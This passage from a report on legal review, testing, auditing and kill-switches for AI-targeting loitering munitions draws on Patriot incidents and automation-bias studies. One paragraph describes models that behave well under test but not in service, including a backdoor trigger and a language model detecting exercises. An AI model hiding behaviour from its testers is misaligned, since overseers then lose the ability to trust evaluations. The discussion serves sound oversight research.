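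They suggest that lawyers in individual units could write preliminary reviews, or that the central office could set up a fast-track board and use AI to help decide which cases are urgent. They also propose delegating some reviews to theatre commanders, who run operations across a region, and their legal staff. In one version, the central office would review the basic weapon and the theatre command would review modifications to it. The Army would also define a substantial modification more strictly and decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires another review.

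Central review can delay an update until it is out of date. If, hypothetically, engineers take three days to retrain a model and a central office takes four weeks to review it, the update arrives after 31 days, which is always too late against an enemy who changes disguise every month. Ukrainian teams have retrained models within days, and an office that takes weeks could not keep up with them. Delay can also harm civilians if the update awaiting approval is the one that stops a munition from attacking tractors.

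Buchan's article suggests possible drawbacks of delegation. Commanders may conduct reviews under Article 36, but with complex AI they and their legal advisers may not understand the technology or be able to reach the engineers who do. They may also lack expertise in other bodies of law that a review covers, such as human rights law. This objection is weaker against this proposal than against reviews in the field, because a theatre headquarters has more lawyers than a battalion. Independence is a bigger problem, because the commander who wants the update would be in charge of the people checking it. McKee, the judge advocate for US Army Europe and Africa, is a senior lawyer in such a headquarters.

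Delegation also saves only the lawyers' time. A lawyer in the theatre still needs to know how often the new version mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks, and approving it faster doesn't help if nobody has tested for this. Pump Court Chambers urges manufacturers to keep change logs that show exactly what differs between releases, and to supply each update with its own test evidence. Reviewers could then start with the changes, wherever they were based.

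### Approving a range of changes in advance

Another way to save time is for lawyers to approve a range of changes in advance, so that engineers can alter the weapon within that range without another review. West and colleagues want something similar for Australian units, and the American rule about the "scope" of an earlier approval allows it in practice. Under Buchan's test, a change within a well-chosen range would arguably not be material.

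Approving a range of values works best when the setting is a threshold. Raising the threshold doesn't turn any new object into a target, so the lawyers can approve every threshold of 0.85 or higher based on tests at 0.85, the worst case.

Retraining has no such worst case, because nobody can translate a limit on learned weights into a limit on what the weapon will attack. The range therefore has to be defined by results. The approval might allow a retrained model to enter service if it looks for the same listed vehicles, operates in the same region, and wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of the civilian vehicles in a fixed collection of test images. Checking this is quick, but the check is only as good as the collection. The approval should therefore require engineers to add every newly discovered mistake to the collection, which is a modest form of what Kwik recommends.

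Small losses in accuracy can also add up if each update is compared only with the version before it. Suppose the approval lets each version's rate of wrongly flagging civilian vehicles rise by up to 0.05 percentage points. A model that starts at 0.1% could reach 0.6% after ten updates, although each update complied. Among 9,900 civilian vehicles, wrong flags would rise from about 10 to about 59. Comparing each version with the one the lawyers reviewed would prevent this.

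Advance approval is hard to defend when it covers only a procedure. If lawyers have approved only a promise to retrain, test and release a weapon, they don't know what the resulting weapon will be like, and it is difficult to see how they could have determined whether its use would be lawful. Lawyers who have seen the worst permitted version, by contrast, have in effect reviewed the whole range of permitted versions.

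### Can anyone review a weapon that keeps learning?

Online learning is the hardest case because the weapon may change between the review and the first strike. Kwik quotes a warning that this could make a review "invalid immediately upon the use of the system", but thinks the concern is often overstated because changing individual weights doesn't fundamentally change how an algorithm behaves. This argument is more convincing for one small adjustment than for the combined effect of thousands.

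Before the army releases the weapon, reviewers could try to examine everything it might learn. They would have to foresee the situations that could prompt it to change, work out how it would change in each, and decide whether the result would be lawful. This may be feasible for a munition that can learn only how to steer in strong wind, but there are far too many possibilities for one that can revise how it identifies tanks, especially when an enemy is trying to mislead it.

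The alternative is to review the weapon repeatedly while it is in service. But Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. If a munition learns something on Monday and lawyers examine it on Friday, it operates for four days with logic that nobody has reviewed. Repeated reviews can serve the article's purpose only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and anything it could reasonably learn before the next review. The army would have to restrict the learning to fit the timetable, or review the weapon more often.

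Some kinds of learning need less scrutiny than others. A munition might learn to approach tanks from behind, where their armour is thinner, making it more efficient against the same targets with no obvious added danger to civilians. It might also learn that tanks are easiest to hit when parked beside houses. Attacking them there would also be more efficient, but it would change the risk to people in the houses, so a lawyer should review the new behaviour. Designers could prevent such attacks by setting a minimum distance from buildings that the learning process cannot alter, and reviewers could then check that fixed rule.

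If 500 munitions each learn from their own experience and each needs a monthly review, the army would have to conduct 6,000 reviews a year. Software could report which munitions had changed enough to need attention, as long as the reporting function stayed separate from the part that learns. The army could also combine what all 500 had learned into one new version and review that before installing it, which would be manageable but would no longer be online learning.

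When engineers can't show that a system is predictable, Buchan says reviewers can restrict it to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control for as long as it is in use. If those measures are impossible or inadequate, reviewers can refuse to approve it. Refusal seems to be the only one of these options that would work for a munition that learns new targets while it circles over a battlefield, out of radio contact.

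## What can testing and auditing show about a changed system?

Lawyers who review an updated munition need evidence of what it will now attack, and engineers and auditors have to supply it. If the army had investigated the new recognition model before the strike on the tractor, testers could have run the model on pictures of farm vehicles and found that it rated certain tractors as likely tanks. Engineers with access to the training images could have found a probable cause, for example that almost none of the images showed a tractor. Auditors could have found the date the supplier installed the model in the army's records, but no evidence that anyone in the army had approved it.

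The army would want all of this evidence, because a model with every required signature may still attack tractors. An excellent test result doesn't show that the munitions in the depot carry the tested version, and training data with many examples of tractors doesn't guarantee that the model learned to recognise them.

### How many trials does a new version need?

Let *p* be the probability that a model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. If the trials are independent, the chance that the model gets through *n* of them without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no mistakes want to know how large *p* could be before a clean run would be too lucky to believe. They usually draw the line at a 5% chance, so they solve

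(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a mistake, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. A model with a higher error rate would have failed the test at least 95% of the time.

If the system makes one mistake during testing, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.74, so the testers would need about 4,740 trials with no further mistakes to support the same claim. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't a very strict standard. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, it produced about 10 wrong flags.

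Testing for rarer failures takes far more trials. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. It uses an estimate that human drivers cause at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. By the 3/*n* rule, a car would have to drive about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident to show that it was as safe.

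If each version needs 3,000 trials, an army that installs a new version every two weeks and tests each one from scratch would need about 78,000 trials a year. How long this takes depends on the kind of trial. A computer can score 3,000 pictures in minutes, but 3,000 live flights at 20 a day would take 150 days, and ten newer versions would have come out before the testers finished.

Frequent updates also weaken the 95% figure. A version that wrongly flags exactly 1 in 1,000 vehicles has a 5% chance of a clean run. If a supplier submits 26 such versions in a year and the testers use fresh vehicles each time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. To keep that yearly chance to 5%, the testers would need about 6,200 clean trials per version, or roughly 160,000 a year.

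All these figures assume independent trials, and 3,000 pictures may provide far fewer than 3,000 of those. If testers film 100 tractors and take 30 frames of each, the model will probably give much the same answer for every frame of a given tractor. In the worst case they have only 100 independent trials, and a test with no errors shows an error rate below 3% rather than below 0.1%.

### Ways to test less

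Engineers often get by with fewer trials. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs without a failure may demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The calculation above gives 22 runs for the same claim, so an assumption has to replace the other eight.

Regression testing repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has broken. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells testers to automate these tests as far as possible. Regression tests are sufficient only if the old test cases still cover whatever matters, so they would probably have missed the tractor loaded with branches.

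Engineers can also run the old and new models on the same pictures and examine only those on which the answers differ, a method called differential testing. If the models disagree on 50 of 10,000 unlabelled pictures, people have to check only those 50. The method assumes that the old model was nearly always right, because it can't reveal cases where both models make the same mistake.

Simulation can supply situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. Its results depend on the virtual world matching the real one in the features the model relies on, and the engineers may not know which features those are. A virtual tractor with unnaturally tidy branches might score 0.70 when a real one would score 0.91. The US manual therefore requires evidence that a simulation represents the system and its surroundings faithfully, and some of that evidence has to come from real trials.

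Assessors can also reduce the testing needed by counting the old version's record as evidence for the new one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses a cautious way to do this, called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors write down only the beliefs they can defend, such as how confident they are that the new system is no worse than the old. They then calculate the most pessimistic result that any set of starting assumptions consistent with those beliefs could give. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), researchers have used this method for systems that appear to improve on the ones they replace.

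The method depends heavily on how sure engineers are that a retrained model is no worse than the old one. If they are only 90% sure, the old tests can't by themselves justify 95% confidence in the retrained model. For cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the version of the software that the claim is about. Past improvement may help to predict how a new version will do, but reliability can fall as well as rise between versions, so each version needs some road testing of its own.

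Aircraft makers build up evidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that Airbus A320s had already made over 62 million flights, whereas there might be only a thousand test flights before certification. Those test flights need only justify confidence in a small fleet for, say, its first six months. If nothing goes wrong in that time, the record justifies a larger fleet for the next six. An army could likewise release a few munitions first, but this would work badly for a model that changes every two weeks, since the count of failure-free uses would restart with each version. Failures would also be harder to detect than aircraft crashes, because an army may never learn that a munition hit a tractor.

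### Why a good result may not hold in combat

The 3/*n* rule applies only to traffic like that in the test. Suppose 1 in 2,000 civilian vehicles in the test area is a tractor loaded with branches, and the model attacks every one of them. Its overall error rate is 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 1,000, and there is about a 22% chance that 3,000 trials would include no such tractor. At harvest time, loaded tractors become 1 in 50 of the civilian vehicles on the road. The model now wrongly attacks 2% of civilian traffic, twenty times the limit.

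An enemy can do this on purpose. Kwik points out that an attacker needs to find only one input that fools the software, while the defender can guard only against weaknesses it knows about. Such weaknesses can be hard to guess. In an experiment Kwik describes, researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat, and image classifiers classified it as an elephant, though people could still see a cat. An army learns little from random trials about how its munitions would perform against an opponent who searches for similar weaknesses.

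The Department of Defense concedes in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include models' sensitivity to small changes in input and their dependence on training data. It adds that rapid configuration changes make it even harder to generalise from particular tests.

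The manual of December 2024 partly remedies this by requiring testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, include unfamiliar kinds of examples, and add to it over time. Testers must also try to fool the system and corrupt its data, as an enemy would. These procedures suit a recognition model that stays fixed between updates. The manual excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature, so it has no procedure for a language model that ranks targets or a munition that learns by trial and error.

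### When a model behaves differently under test

A model can do better in a test than in service even if nobody intends it to. If developers see the test pictures, they may keep adjusting the model until it does well on those pictures. The independent collection is meant to prevent this, but it works only while it stays secret. Developers who learn the score after each of 26 attempts can fit the model to the hidden pictures too, by keeping whatever raised the score.

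The tested model may also differ slightly from the one in the field. Engineers often compress a model to run on a drone's small chip, and under the US manual, testers should consider the effects. If compression raises a tractor's score from 0.89 to 0.91, the tractor crosses the 0.90 threshold and becomes a target. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same images can produce different models. An army should therefore install the exact file it tested rather than a new model trained the same way.

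People behave differently in tests, too. In Kwik's hypothetical case of the chatbot that favoured speed when officers sounded urgent, testers might have caught the fault by simulating a stressful operation. But Kwik thinks this might not have worked, because testers who know they are in an exercise may not write as frightened officers do.

A system might also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Someone who tampered with a recognition model could train it to behave normally until a particular painted symbol appeared, and ordinary tests would almost certainly miss this. A recognition model that scores one picture at a time has little information that could reveal a test, but a language model that can detect urgency in the wording of a request could also detect signs of an exercise.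 Testers can reduce these risks by copying real requests and sensor feeds as closely as possible, and by comparing test results with records of how the system performed in service.

### Looking inside the model and its data

Inspection can reveal dangers that no test triggered. The US manual calls for testers to have access to the training data and technical specifications, and for contracts to cover the trained model. Engineers can then count the tractors in the training images, check whether people labelled them correctly, and make sure that no test image also appears in the training data. If the training images include no loaded tractors, testers know to photograph some next.

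The learned weights are much less informative, and a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, according to the guidebook. The guidebook recommends supplementing physical tests with "formal methods", which engineers can sometimes use to prove mathematically that software has certain properties. For the munition, they might prove that the program respects the map boundary as long as its navigation system gives the correct position, but not that it never mistakes a tractor for a tank.

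Interpretability research tries to find out why a model gave a particular answer. Heatmaps, a common tool, colour the parts of a picture that did most to raise or lower the model's score for an answer. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) illustrates their use on a submarine. The software can't classify a boat in the periscope as military or civilian. Heatmaps show that a harpoon has raised the score for "military", and the operator can see that the harpoon belongs to a fishing boat. A sensor manufacturer and a research institute devised this example, so it shows what heatmaps are for but not how often they help.

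For the tractor, a heatmap might have highlighted the branches. That would have been a valuable warning, but it would have explained only one picture and wouldn't have shown whether the model was reacting to the branches' texture, their ragged outline or the way they hid the wheels. Kwik cautions that explanations can be wrong or misleading. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prioritize real-world performance over interpretability because researchers have no agreed standard for interpreting complex models.

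Their ranking seems right when an army is deciding whether to release a new version, because a model with a high error rate is dangerous even if its explanation is sensible. But engineers can use explanations to design better tests. If a heatmap highlights the branches, they can remove the branches from the picture and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, they should distrust the heatmap. They can also photograph other vehicles carrying branches.

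An explanation that takes an operator a minute to check is no use for a weapon that strikes within seconds of finding a target. For autonomous weapons, interpretability can help before release and after an incident, but rarely while the weapon is operating.

### What an audit trail should contain

After the strike on the tractor, investigators would want to know which software made the decision, where it came from and who let it into service. A sound audit trail would include:

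- Version identifiers. A program can calculate a short digital fingerprint from the model, threshold and rules, and any change to them produces a different fingerprint. The munition should report its fingerprint at launch, so that nobody has to rely on the inventory name.
- Data provenance. For each version, the developers record where the training images came from, who labelled them and what they added or removed since the last version.
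- Approval records. These name the people who approved the version, the test results they saw and the conditions they attached.
- A log of each engagement. It holds the time, the position, the sensor image, the score and the rules that the object satisfied.

The US manual requires testers to track versions of both data and models. It also calls for "model cards", short documents that describe a model's purpose and performance, and for ways to detect changes in the incoming data and to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. Pump Court Chambers advises manufacturers to build weapons that record what they do and why as part of normal operation, so that nobody has to reconstruct the evidence afterwards.

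With a complete trail, investigators can replay the decision. They feed the stored image to the version used in flight and confirm that it scores the tractor at 0.91. If the previous version scores the same image at 0.62, below the threshold, they have shown that the update pushed the score over the threshold. Without the image or the old version, they could only guess at the update's effect.

A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so it has to transmit the engagement log first, which jamming may prevent. The army would still have the approval records and the software fingerprint taken at launch. These would show which decision logic the munition was carrying, but not what its sensors detected. The people whose actions the log records should not be able to edit it, so another organisation should hold a copy.

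Even a perfect audit trail shows only what people did, not how carefully they did it. An officer who approves a new version in 20 seconds leaves the same signature as one who spends a day on it. Recording which test results the officer opened, and for how long, would help, though officers who know this may leave the results open while they do something else.

### A public audit of military AI

Public audits of particular AI weapons are hard to find, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has examined how the Pentagon manages AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, looked at a small selection of AI uses, including automatic target recognition, from the 378 that the Pentagon had reported by February.

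NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each from a different project. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since a team has to look for risks to find them. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in service. Some projects were at an early stage, which partly excuses that answer, but a team with no plan for monitoring is unlikely to build the logs it needs.

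The GAO also found that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, or one person for every 126 reported uses. The Pentagon agreed with recommendations to address the shortage and define the oversight office's responsibilities, but had not carried them out by 22 October. In an earlier audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General had found that the department's AI policy and its plan for carrying out its AI strategy were overdue.

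A survey of ten officials can't show how common these problems are, and it gives no error rates for any system. A civilian case comes closer to an audit of a model's records. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* summarises a GAO review of a tool that the Department of Homeland Security uses to detect personal information. The department had fully implemented four of eleven key practices. It had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool or assessed whether those data were reliable. Auditors could establish this without running the tool, and they could ask the same questions about a munition.

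### Who could do the auditing?

The developer knows the most about a new version and has the strongest interest in it passing review. Pump Court Chambers tells manufacturers that a state's reviewers can't do their job without them, because the evidence is in the developer's design, data and test results. The chambers is partly promoting early legal advice, but its description is accurate. A developer can influence the outcome of a review without falsifying anything, by choosing which results to hand over.

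Commercial secrecy limits inspection more than it limits testing. Government testers can run a supplier's model on their own pictures without seeing the supplier's code or training images, but they need a copy of the model. If it runs only on the supplier's server, the supplier sees the secret test pictures, and the testers can't confirm that the version they tested is the one that will later choose targets. Contracts can secure this access, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies, including the Defense Department, were missing chances to share what they had learned about contract terms on data rights and testing.

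Military secrecy rules out most outsiders, so the natural auditor is a government body with security clearance that doesn't answer to the people who want the weapon. The United States has such a body, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the manual. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025), Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and that redundant functions were getting in the way of fielding the best systems quickly.

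GAO (2026) reported in June that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. When work stopped on a support contract, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts and that the remaining officers have more programmes to watch, some in fields they don't know well. Even if some duplication deserved cutting, an office in this condition would struggle to examine even one weapon if a new version appeared every two weeks.

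The public can also see less of the office's work. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported the end of the office's public reports in August. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has archived earlier annual reports after they became much harder to find. Classified reports can still reach officials and members of Congress with clearance, but outside engineers can no longer use public reports to spot a weak method.

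An auditor such as the GAO could fill part of the gap without repeating 3,000 trials, by checking whether the test office had tested each version and whether anyone had overruled the office. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard British guidance from 2024 as a promising start because it proposes third-party audits, though the guidance isn't binding. Engineers with security clearance from outside the armed forces could carry out such audits, as long as the supplier didn't choose or pay them.

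### Shared standards for testing

Simmons-Edler and colleagues make five recommendations. The most relevant to weapons whose software changes is their call for international validation standards. They would also ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human supervision, and from commanding human soldiers. They want international rules on when civilian AI models, computing centres and researchers become lawful military targets, and they ask universities and companies to state publicly how they keep civilian research separate from military work.

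Those standards would include benchmarks for behaviour, limits on how far performance may fall in unfamiliar surroundings, and records of failures that appear only after deployment. A voluntary group of states would maintain the standards in a standing forum and revise them as new failures were found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer this to a fixed treaty because the technology changes quickly. Each government would use its own staff to test its weapons, so it wouldn't have to reveal sensitive details.

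Such standards could settle questions that US Directive 3000.09 leaves open. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that the directive doesn't define a "substantial" update or say how often to re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. A shared standard might, for instance, require a fresh evaluation whenever a new version's outputs differ from the approved one's on more than a set share of test pictures. Engineers could measure that difference within hours of finishing the new version.

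The weakness is that each government would assess its own weapons, perhaps with a test office as short of staff as the American one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the group could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but don't explain how it could do this without seeing the sensitive details. Governments could at least publish the number of trials and the pass mark for each version without revealing the test pictures. A legislator could then ask why a munition with 26 versions in a year had only one set of test results.

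## Can an operator stop the weapon in time?

Even careful testers will sometimes approve a version that attacks tractors. Once the munition is in the air, the tractor driver's life depends on whether somebody or something can stop it. A kill-switch is any way to stop a weapon after it has been activated, and armed forces already use some. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of experts and government representatives, describes C-RAM, a gun system that defends military bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its commander can switch it off at any time, and its rounds self-destruct to reduce the risk of hurting anyone if they miss.

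### Five kinds of kill-switch

The designers of a loitering munition could choose from at least five kinds of switch, which behave differently when an enemy jams the radio link:

- A human abort command. The operator presses a button, and a radio signal makes the munition break off its attack. Under jamming the signal doesn't arrive, so the attack continues.
- Continued permission. The munition may attack only while a person keeps renewing its permission, for example by holding down a switch. Jamming blocks the renewals, so the munition stops when its last permission runs out.
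- A timer. The munition shuts down after, say, 40 minutes. Jamming doesn't affect a clock on board, but the timer won't prevent a mistake in minute 12 either.
- Self-deactivation on loss of contact. The munition shuts down if it has received no signal from its base for a set time, so jamming triggers the switch. A computer can send the signal automatically, which means that an intact link doesn't prove anyone is watching.
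- Self-destruction. The munition blows itself up away from its target. Jamming blocks a command to do this, but a timer or a loss of contact could also set it off.

If a weapon needs continued permission to attack, the operator can stop it by letting go of a switch, just as they could with an abort command. This still works under jamming, because the weapon breaks off when permission stops arriving. But it is hard to choose how long each permission should last. If it lasts 10 seconds, a munition that loses contact at the start of a 10-second dive will finish the dive. If it lasts 2 seconds, the munition will break off in time, but it will also break off whenever a hill blocks the signal for 2 seconds. The duration is also a setting, so somebody could lengthen it after lawyers had approved a shorter one.

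Cutting a munition's motor in the air is not enough to stop it. If it is flying at 30 metres a second and is 60 metres from a tractor, it could still hit the tractor 2 seconds later. The stop switch has to disarm the warhead or steer the munition away, and preferably do both.

### A ten-second dive

Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres a second turns towards a tractor 300 metres away. It will arrive in 10 seconds. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 4 to decide to abort, and the command takes 1 second to reach the drone. That adds up to 8 seconds and leaves 2 to spare.

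A shorter distance or a faster drone can remove the margin. The drone covers 240 metres in 8 seconds, so if it turns towards the tractor from any closer, the operator can't stop it in time. At 60 metres a second, it would cover the original 300 metres in 5 seconds and hit the tractor while the operator was still deciding.

Suppose the operator watches twenty drones, looking at the picture from each for 3 seconds in turn, so a full round takes a minute. The operator can stop a bad dive only if they are already looking at that drone's picture when the dive starts, or reach it within the next 2 seconds. That covers 5 seconds in every 60, so the operator would miss eleven bad dives out of twelve.

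An alarm at the start of every dive would direct the operator to the right picture, but would help less if several drones attacked together. The operator spends 7 seconds noticing and deciding about one drone, then another 8 stopping the next. If the second dive began less than 5 seconds after the first, the command to stop it would arrive too late. A button that aborted all twenty attacks would be quicker, but would also stop the good attacks.

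Nobody has found a general limit on how many drones one person can supervise, because the number depends on the task and the display. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Adding two drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight or twelve lowered it. The viewers were members of the public, and noticing a missing drone is much simpler than judging a target. Still, the result suggests operators will perform worst just after taking over a colleague's drones.

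In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini treat swarming as a reason to require closer human control, because it can make a weapon less predictable. Their caution seems right, but an army that buys a swarm so that one soldier can run twenty drones is trying to involve fewer people.

Some participants at the ICRC meeting doubted that defensive guns leave enough time for anyone to intervene. A speaker replied that C-RAM operates only for limited periods and that nobody had reported any collateral damage in the previous 11 years. This good record doesn't show that an operator could have stopped a bad shot.

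### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how both safeguards failed during the invasion of Iraq. After the invasion, Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's work on Patriot operators' vigilance.

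On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which found that the classification criteria in the system's decision logic were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and that the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

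The crew had about a minute to decide, six times as long as the operator had in the drone example. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They had little other information. The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly, but it had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

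US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, argue that the people in the loop lacked the information they needed to doubt the system. That seems fair, and it means a longer delay would have helped only if the crew had used it to find out more or had held their fire.

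As an improvised safeguard, commanders then left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing the pilot.

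Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook a U.S. Navy jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), so involving more people did not provide an independent check. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who in its view had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks the board's judgement relied on hindsight. The brake failed because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what releasing it would do.

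The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine did any damage. But the panel also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so even rare errors were likely to bring down friendly aircraft. The panel called for more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

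*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Later upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it didn't reach operator training. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air. The officers who were supposed to catch the software's mistakes therefore had little practice at doing so and did not know which mistakes to expect.

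### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

A recent experiment is fairly reassuring about errors of commission, in which an operator follows wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young members of the public from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets had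 an estimated chance of about 8% of following it, and members of the public about 18%.

Military training may explain the difference, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials, though Kahn and colleagues concede that some people may have been confident in their original answer. The experiment did not test errors of omission, which matter more for an operator who supervises an autonomous weapon because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

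A medical experiment comes closer to the problem of a weapon whose software has got worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including some final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

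Half the participants had to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, a safeguard many designers recommend against automation bias. This group did worse in the final ten recordings, scoring 52% against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided diagnoses stayed about as accurate as before, but they lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI.

The experiment can't show how soldiers would behave, and the final recordings were unusual because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture. But the participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, while the drone operator has 10 seconds. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that military models that advise commanders may drift in ways operators can't detect, and this result makes the warning more plausible.

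People seem more likely to accept a system's mistakes after it has started well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers were accurate 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. An operator who has watched a munition find ten real tanks may be similarly slow to question its eleventh target.

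Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, whereas several of the studies that found it used online workers with little reason to check the answers. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure increased reliance on the machine in some experiments and reduced it in others.

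Good training can probably reduce automation bias. After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley writes that similar mistakes still happened during tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly in situations operators had not trained for. Hawley also complains that officials consider a weapon under human control if there is "a warm body at the system's control station".

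### Stopping a weapon after an update

An operator recognises a mistake by comparing what the weapon is doing with what it normally does. After an update, the operator's sense of what is normal still comes from the old version. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system. It cites research in which updates disrupted people's understanding of an AI, and their joint accuracy with it dropped sharply until they had relearned how it behaved.

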